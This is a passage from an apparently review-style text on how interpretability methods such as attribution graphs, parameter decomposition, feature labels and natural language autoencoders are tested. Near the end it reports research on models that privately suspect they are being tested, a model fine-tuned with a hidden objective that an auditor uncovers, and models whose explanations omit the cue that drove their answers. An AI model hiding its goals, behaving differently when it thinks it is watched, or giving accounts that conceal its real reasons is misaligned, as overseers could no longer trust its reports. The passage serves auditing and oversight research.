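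The result is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. The main rival explanation is that the model has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin and the Texas features are a by-product, but then the swap should have had no effect, because the prompt still contains "Dallas". Damage to the model could have removed "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted.

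It doesn't show how much of the original answer depended on that representation. Suppose the logit of "Austin" exceeds that of "Sacramento" by 3, of which 2 comes from a memorised link and 1 from the Texas features. Here is what different interventions would do:

| Intervention | From the memorised link | From the state features | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | Austin |
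| Remove Texas | 2 | 0 | 2 | Austin |
| Insert California at normal strength | 2 | −1 | 1 | Austin |
| Insert California at four times normal strength | 2 | −4 | −2 | Sacramento |

The last swap succeeds even though the two-step route supplied only a third of the original difference. To estimate how much each route contributes, researchers need to report the strength of the inserted features, the change in logit difference at normal strength, and the effect of removing the Texas features without inserting others.

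The swap also tests only the second step directly. To check that "Dallas" activates the Texas features, we would suppress the Dallas features and see whether the Texas features weaken. The graph describes only one prompt, so we would need to test other cities and wordings before saying that the model generally finds capitals this way.

### Testing graphs of an image generator

Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs in the original FLUX.1[schnell] because the local replacement model matches the graphs by construction. They used 86 graphs of features in the image and text streams. From each graph, they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model at a single position, and measured how the inputs to the other 29 changed. The rest of the model ran normally, so attention could change too.

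They compared the size of each change with the graph's influence score. The table gives the average correlation per graph, with the range in brackets, and how much of the target feature's input came from other features and from error terms:

| | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 51 | 35 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.68 (0.35 to 0.90) | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.73) |
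| Linear correlation (Pearson) | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.91) | 0.74 (0.37 to 0.93) |
| Input from features | 46% | 84% |
| Input from error terms | 30% | 3.5% |

A few strong effects can dominate the linear correlation, whereas the rank correlation gives every pair equal weight. In both streams, the graphs were better at identifying the strongest effects than at ordering the weaker ones. Features with similar influence scores could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The text-stream graphs attributed far more of the target's input to features but ranked the effects less accurately, so a graph with a small share of error terms still needs to be tested by perturbing the original model.

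The correlations also ignore the direction of an effect. If a graph predicts that one feature suppresses another, but the first actually activates the second, the test can still count this as a success. The 86 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may not be typical. For image-stream targets, the median rank correlation was 0.69 in FLUX.1[schnell] and lower in two other image generators, at 0.64 in FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 in SD3.5-medium.

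Some of the case studies do test direction. In one graph, a text feature that is active on the word "dog" has negative edges to cat features. If it suppresses them, reversing it should make a cat more likely. Reversing it alone didn't turn the dog into a cat in any of 36 images. Mazur and colleagues had expected this because the dog features were still active. Suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 2.8 per cent of images, and doing both produced one in 36.1 per cent. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that they suppressed the dog features less strongly in the combined test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the text feature. They also multiplied activations by factors between −20 and −60, which may push the model far outside its normal range.

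Another experiment asked whether the graph is any better than a simpler way of choosing features. The model often draws a white stop sign as red. To correct such errors, Mazur and colleagues suppressed an image feature for red together with three text features, which they chose either from the graph or by how often they were active alongside the red feature. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 240 images per method:

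| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over the simpler method in producing the right colour was not statistically significant, but the graph destroyed fewer objects. Without that comparison, the rise from 36.2 to 82.1 per cent would have looked like much stronger support for the graph.

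## Testing a decomposition of the weights

A transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of network, so it may reach the same outputs through a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and identifies which pieces the model needs on a given input. Switching off any of the pieces leaves a network with the original architecture. But we can write a matrix as a sum in infinitely many ways, so a decomposition may have the wrong pieces or mark as unnecessary some pieces that the model uses.

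### From toy models to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains a set of components that add up to the original weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the few highest-scoring components, and trains them to reproduce the model's output. Each component must also be simple. Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, explains in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that without this condition, a single component containing the entire network would qualify.

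An APD component is as large as the model, so the method takes a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a successor that needs less, SPD, which uses small pieces of single matrices and trains a second network to predict which pieces the model needs. The paper tests SPD on toy models with known mechanisms. One model compresses a long list of inputs, most of them zero, into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs the list. Each input uses only its own column of the weight matrix, so a correct decomposition has one piece per column.

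*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all of a language model except its embeddings. They trained the model themselves, and it has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is abbreviated VPD because APD was taken.

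### Subcomponents, importance values and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder Δ:

W = Σ **U**_c **V**_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the activation **x** along one direction, **V**, and writes along another, **U**. Its contribution is (**V** · **x**) **U**. If **x** = (1, 2), **V** = (1, 1) and **U** = (0, 2), the contribution is 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). For a subcomponent with **V** = (2, −1), **V** · **x** = 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so we could remove it without changing the output on this input.

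For every subcomponent at every token position, a separate network predicts a causal importance value *g* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that we can remove any fraction of it. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask *m*:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

The number *r* lies between 0 and 1, so the mask lies between *g* and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with the masks applied. VPD computes it twice, once with random values of *r* and once with values optimized by gradient ascent to maximize the loss. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work without it too.

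Other terms in the training loss keep Δ small, push importance values towards zero, and add an extra penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often. This penalty discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent needed at *s* positions, it is roughly *s* × log₂(1 + *s*). The penalty is about 25 for one subcomponent needed at 8 positions, but only about 19 in total for two subcomponents needed at 4 positions each.

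The network that predicts importance is itself hard to interpret. From the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also processes the text in both directions, while the language model uses only earlier tokens. This is reasonable up to a point, since whether the model needs some information at one position may depend on later tokens. But the list of important parts then comes from a larger network with more information, so we have to test the list instead of taking it as a readout of the model.

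### Why joint removal is too weak a test

The simplest test removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Like causal scrubbing, it can miss parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part contributes 5 to an output and two others contribute +3 and −3. Someone claims that only the first part matters:

| Other parts left on | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 5 |
| Only the +3 | 8 |
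| Only the −3 | 2 |

Removing both parts together leaves the output at 5, so the claim passes. But removing either part alone changes the output by 3. VPD requires every combination of removals to preserve the output, so both parts would need an importance of 1.

Random masks reveal this error only partly. If we multiply the two parts by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the shift averages 1 but can reach 3. The gap widens with more parts, and with 100 such pairs the shift is typically about 12 but can reach 300. A decomposition can therefore do well under random masks and fail badly under masks chosen to cause large shifts. Bushnaq and colleagues found such failures when they trained without the adversarial loss.

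They give a more extreme example of what joint removal allows. A decomposition could have an invented component for each text in the training data, chosen to give the right output on that text, with all the other components marked as unimportant there. It would reproduce every output, but only as a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Switching on components that belong to other texts would change the output, so the decomposition would fail the stricter test.

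The same requirement is meant to let researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on text A and another explains it on text B. If no combination of unimportant parts affects the output, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts.

It is less clear whether +3 and −3 should count as two parts. If they belong to one mechanism, it makes sense to remove them only together. VPD tests subcomponents separately and groups them into larger components afterwards, so it can penalise a decomposition for removals that split a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this but don't know how much it matters in practice.

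### What survives in a 67-million-parameter model

The decomposition began with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At each token position the model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent. That is an average of between eight and nine for each of the 24 weight matrices, which can have a rank of up to 768.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with different masks, leaving out Δ. They also report pretraining compute recovered, the percentage of the original model's training after which it had reached the same loss:

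| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance value | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

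The fourth row shows that the model with only its important parts, whose loss is 0.23 higher, predicts text no better than the original did after an eighth of its training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large share of the training compute. Even the increase of 0.01 from omitting Δ is equivalent to losing more than a sixth of that compute.

The random masks do less damage than removing every part marked unimportant, because on average they leave half of each such part in place. So these parts still help the model collectively. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they could easily have improved the scores for complete removal by training on complete removal, as the lookup table illustrates. Their poor scores partly reflect a choice to train for a harder test.

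For comparison, they cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8 to 27 per cent while replacing the weights throughout a model. But the 27 per cent figure isn't a fair comparison, because it comes from random masks that leave unimportant parts partly on, while a sparse autoencoder uses only its active features. The two models also differ greatly in size and training, which affects how much compute a given loss corresponds to.

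### How the decomposition fares against a determined search

The adversarial test starts from fresh values of *r* and improves them step by step. More steps don't permit larger removals, but give the search longer to find a harmful combination:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens. Giving them all the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than one that assigns equal probabilities. It gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the search has altered only parts that are unimportant according to the decomposition.

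Bushnaq and colleagues call this less robust than they would like, but they argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive ones add a little noise. Suppose 500 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 each subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. A search that removes only the negative ones raises the logit by 5, even though each circuit has little effect by itself. If we required robustness to this search, we would have to count all 1,000 circuits as important, and the explanation would no longer be short.

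The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results above. Noise of this kind differs from text to text, so Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same *r* for a given subcomponent on all 128 texts in a batch. The values of *r* therefore can't be fitted to a single text, yet the search still finds combinations that ruin the output. This suggests faults that affect many texts at once. But the search has tens of thousands of values to adjust, so it may have fitted the noise in that particular batch. Applying the same values of *r* to new texts would help to show which explanation is right.

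They also propose a practical standard, under which a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals someone might realistically make. For instance, a researcher who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the parts that matter only on biology texts, and the model should then behave normally on other texts. This standard is sensible but hard to apply without knowing which removals people will want. Testing random masks or the worst case is a poor substitute, because nobody edits a model at random and the worst case may never arise.

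We could test more directly whether explanations can be combined by switching on the parts that matter on text B while the model processes text A, and checking that the output on A stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest concentrating the adversarial search on combinations like these. They say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, so we shouldn't yet treat its local explanations as pieces of a complete one.

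### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs and found that, at the same level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP or active parameters. But each method had its usual training, so VPD was trained to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations.

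They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well, and VPD's general advantage disappeared. The best transcoders now did better when tested under the conditions they had been trained for. These conditions differ in what each transcoder receives as input. It can receive the original model's activations, or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss when all four MLPs are replaced:

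| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what each MLP does. The large losses off the diagonal support this conclusion. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, with loss rising by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were inserted together.

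VPD's stability is weaker evidence that it has found the real mechanisms, because its training masks random subsets of the weight matrices. That training therefore includes something like both conditions, while each transcoder was trained on only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the two conditions would make a fairer comparison.

The researchers also examined feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. When they gave VPD between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, 6,500 to 7,000 stayed active in every case. The number of active transcoder features, however, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because they are available.

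A second check is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many parts in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. They found that 57 per cent of parts had multiple matches for per-layer transcoders, and 2.7 per cent for VPD. But even when two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, the average similarity between an output direction and its closest counterpart in the other run is 0.48, just below the threshold. Many VPD parts may therefore have no second match because they have no match at all.

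For whole subcomponents, which include the reading direction, the average similarity between runs rises from 0.01 before training to only 0.28 after it. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reach 0.81 on their output directions, and those trained on the final output reach 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding a subcomponent shows only that it is one usable description of part of the computation.

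### Six parts or 150

Subcomponents can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. With the importance values used directly as masks, six were enough. When the prediction also had to survive random and adversarial masks, the search kept 150. Here is the probability of "her" with each set:

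| Masks applied | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", so that pathway matters in the original model too. But these six can't be the complete explanation, because other parts can change the prediction when the search switches them partly on.

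Bushnaq and colleagues take the small graph's excessive confidence as further evidence that it is unfaithful. By that reasoning, the large graph also has a problem, because it raises the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000, further from the original than the small graph does. The likely reason is that the pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of agreement with the original output. Both graphs therefore leave out parts that normally favour other words. The large graph is more robust, but Bushnaq and colleagues admit that it is incomplete.

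They believe the same problem affects most published methods for finding circuits, which rarely use adversarial masks. The princess example shows how a small circuit can mislead, and the IOI circuit failed in a similar way when Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful removals. This doesn't mean that most published circuits are wrong, since six parts can suffice when everything else is off even if other parts also contribute. Each circuit would need its own adversarial test.

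### What an attribution graph leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that even an accurate graph isn't a full account of a computation. Each edge in their graphs is the target's sensitivity to a small change in the source, multiplied by the source's activation and importance. It shows how strongly the source influences the target for a single input, but not the function that connects them.

For example, suppose *a* and *b* are both 2. One unit computes *a* + *b* − 3, and another computes the same sum but replaces negative results with zero. Both output 1 and respond equally to small changes, so their graphs are identical, with an edge of 2 from each input. If we remove *a* by setting it to 0, the first unit outputs −1 and the second outputs 0, so we can't predict the result from the graph alone.

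Transcoder graphs have exact edges but describe a replacement model. In VPD's graphs, the nodes are pieces of the original weights, but the edges between them are approximations.

VPD makes it easier to intervene on the original model, particularly in attention layers, where a computation may be spread over several heads. Two subcomponents in the second layer, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, appeared to direct attention to recent tokens across several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing the predicted one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

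Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would produce surprised faces. The edit worked, but the conventional method of training a small adjustment to the same matrix, here on 947 examples, achieved the same effect while changing other predictions less. An adjustment trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. The researchers say they picked a favourable case, so the experiment shows that such edits are possible but not how often they would work.

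### Criticism and outside evidence

A reader commenting on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, worried that the method depends on each part mattering for only a few tokens. The reader objected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active nearly all the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD had found the two subcomponents for attending to recent tokens, even though they are needed almost everywhere. The researcher conceded that it would be hard to separate several circuits in one layer if all were active on every token. The example answers only part of the objection, because it concerns a single behaviour, so VPD did not have to separate two constant ones.

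The evidence so far does not fully support the same post's description of parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports demonstrations on models with up to about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than the Gemma 2 models that have public sparse-autoencoder dictionaries. The survey treats both the method's scalability and the meaning of the parts it produces as open questions.

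Independent researchers don't yet seem to have repeated the results on the 67-million-parameter model. The closest work is Mayner's undated report, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which Goodfire, the company behind VPD, hosts on its site. Mayner reused 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD, and grouped subcomponents by how often the network needed them together. The groups matched the known mechanisms with a score of 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. For the VPD networks, however, he left out ten weight matrices whose subcomponents had failed a quality check. His experiment also takes the importance values as given, so it tests how to group subcomponents, not whether VPD has identified the right ones.

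## Testing explanations written in words

Features and weight subcomponents are vectors, so researchers still have to describe in words what each one does. Some label a single feature, with a phrase such as "active on text about hospitals". Others train a language model to describe a whole activation. Either kind of description can sound plausible but be wrong.

### Scoring a label by when the feature is active

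Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual way of scoring labels. They applied it to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short label.
2. A language model reads the label and other excerpts without the activations, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the neuron is at each token. This step is called simulation.
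3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "The hospital hired nurses" are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 10, 0 and 5. The correlation is 0.97, even though both non-zero predictions are too high, because correlation ignores overall scale.

Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two faster tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and a mixture of texts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the language model judges whether the highlighting fits the label. The highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature in only some of the texts.

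Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. If a feature is active on the full stop after any sentence about hospitals, the label "the word 'hospital'" may do well on detection because it picks out the right texts, but it should fail on fuzzing because it marks the wrong tokens.

### How a broad label can score well

Suppose a feature is active only on texts about hospitals, but someone labels it "medicine". We run a detection test with 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 random texts that don't. Three of the random texts happen to be about medicine:

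| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts active | 100 | 3 |
| Label predicts inactive | 0 | 97 |

The label is right on 197 of 200 texts, or 98.5 per cent. But a feature is usually active on few texts. If this one is active on 100 texts out of 100,000, and 3 per cent of the others are about medicine, the label fits about 3,100 texts, and only about 3 per cent of those activate the feature.

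A better test would include inactive texts that fit the label. If all 100 inactive texts were about medicine but not hospitals, accuracy would drop to 50 per cent. Labels can also be too narrow, especially when they are based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that responds strongly to hospitals and weakly to schools would then look like a hospital feature. To detect this, the test must include texts that activate the feature weakly as well as texts that activate it strongly.

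### Scoring a label by what the feature does

A score for how well a label predicts when a feature is active doesn't measure the feature's effect. Suppose two features are active on the word "hospital", and one raises the logit of "beds" while the other lowers it. The label "mentions of hospitals" gets the same score for both. For the same reason, Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder without changing the SAE's automated interpretability score.

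*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels in two ways. The first test checked whether each neuron is active on all inputs that mention the labelled concept and on no others. The second used interchange interventions to check whether the neuron carries that concept to the output. Even the labels with the highest GPT-4 scores had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons had little or no causal effect in the second. A weak effect means that the label can't explain the model's output through that neuron alone. The label may still name the right concept, since a model may spread one concept over many neurons.

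*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature's label by how well it describes the feature's effect on what the model writes. The model writes some texts with that feature amplified and others with different features amplified. Using only the label, a second language model then tries to pick out the texts written with that feature amplified. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature often failed to capture its effect.

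They also wrote labels based on a feature's effects on the output. One method applies the logit lens to the feature's direction, and another lists the tokens whose probabilities change most when the feature is amplified. These labels described the effects better, and combining them with input-based labels gave the best results on both kinds of test. A complete label therefore has two parts, such as "active on hospitals, makes words for staff more likely", and each part needs its own score. The amplification strength also belongs in the report, because strong amplification can push activations outside their normal range.

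### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation without first dividing it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it describes. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, R, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation **h**. Training minimises the error of the round trip:

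Loss = E[‖**h** − R(V(**h**))‖²]

The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations. This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model. That model wrote them by reading the text before each activation and guessing what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from this style.

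Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that the two copies developed and that only looks like English.

Many of the claims about the input were nevertheless false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once.

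We can check claims about the input against the text, but claims about what the model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations towards or away from this suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. In each case, the share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test generally moved in the expected direction. That share exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced any suspicion in its output.

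They also used edited descriptions to intervene on the model. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

**h**_new = **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖, where **Δ** = R(edited) − R(original)

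Here α sets the strength of the change. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In another experiment, the system prompt described a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. But this result was sensitive to sampling settings and apparently did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

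Both results show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions with roughly the right effect, but they are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were true. Adding a mouse direction might change the rhyme even if the model had no plan involving a rabbit, much as a patch in the subspace illusion can create an effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

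Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. They imagine a description with two claims: the activation occurs on apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would not lower the score much. The score depends on how close the resulting vector is to the original, so a description that identifies the activation can score well even if its account of the activation's role is false.

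They contrast this with interventions such as swapping Texas for California, which could have refuted the explanation. They also point out that the experiments on suspicion of being tested show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that they never treated reconstruction as proof. They recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and checking these by other methods. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, is less cautious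 than their report and presents a method that "does speak for itself".

Šekrst and Geld answer that such checks are missing where they matter most, because nobody knows the truth about a deployed model's hidden aims. This overstates the problem, since researchers can intervene without knowing the truth in advance. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing only the part of a description that concerns the activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score does not support that part. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour matches the edit. They also want NLAs to report that part separately from the rest of the description and to mark untested claims about an activation's role as hypotheses.

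Their argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a true description, but it doesn't show how often descriptions are false. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well one publicly released NLA separates true descriptions from false ones. He ran pairs of descriptions through the reconstructor and checked which gave a vector closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description gave the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When it was compared with versions in which a single claim had been changed to a falsehood about the conversation, it gave the closer vector only 60.2 per cent of the time over 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above chance. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own descriptions were true, but some of them probably contained false claims too, which would bring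 the result closer to 50 per cent.

A better reconstruction can also come with a less useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B. After the first fifth of training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model might have used on a maths problem. They reduced false claims by briefly rewarding statements that a judge could verify, but when they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it doesn't make claims about the model's processing more reliable.

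### Does a description add anything to the prompt?

A description can be accurate and still tell us only what we could have read in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier methods for answering questions about activations. LIT trains a language model for this purpose, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without training it. The questions concerned facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the same model answered from the original text without seeing any activations:

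| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

These accuracies are averages over six kinds of question. Neither method beat the baseline overall, so answering these questions correctly can't show that a method reveals anything about the model's internals.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the prompt from Llama's activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most kinds of question. LIT could therefore work by recovering the prompt, the possibility Barez and colleagues warn about. A describing model can also add its own knowledge. When it had facts that the model under study lacked, it often answered with them.

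Researchers can rule out both possibilities by hiding information in the model under study. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLAs were trained on the versions of the models from before this fine-tuning, and the prompts don't contain the secret words. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. The models' hints might reveal the word, but Bazzani and Mossing found that, in similar versions of Qwen3-8B, descriptions named the word most often at the start of the answer, before the model had written any hints. This is good evidence that NLAs can read information from activations that isn't in the text.

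Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more ambiguous success, in which an automated auditor equipped with an NLA discovered the hidden objective of a modified Haiku 3.5 without searching the model's training data. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the modified model, so the information about the objective could have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activations. The source doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to discover the objective, but researchers could check it by running the same verbaliser on activations from an unmodified model.

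Descriptions can also reveal things that a model can't report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information.

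None of these tests shows whether a description explains why the model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A language model had to predict from the original transcript whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It could also use NLAs, sparse-autoencoder features or a model trained to answer questions about activations.

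None of the three tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying an activation and explaining its role. It may also be because, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest, a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

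### Testing a model's account of its own answer

Researchers can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Its reply may draw on the computation that produced the answer, or it may be a plausible story based on the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for telling these apart and tries it on a case with a known cause.

Eftekharizadeh began multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that a certain option was correct. The option was always wrong. This cue raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study attributed them to the cue in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 6.4 per cent. But a model may still use the cue internally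 while producing an explanation that omits it, so he looked for signs of the cue in the run that produces the explanation.

The standard requires every positive result to beat a control that resembles the intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about which option the cue named:

Cue-specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

| Apparent evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
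|---|---|---|
| A few parts account for most of the effect | These parts matter for any explanation | Parts of the same kind, layer and general importance |
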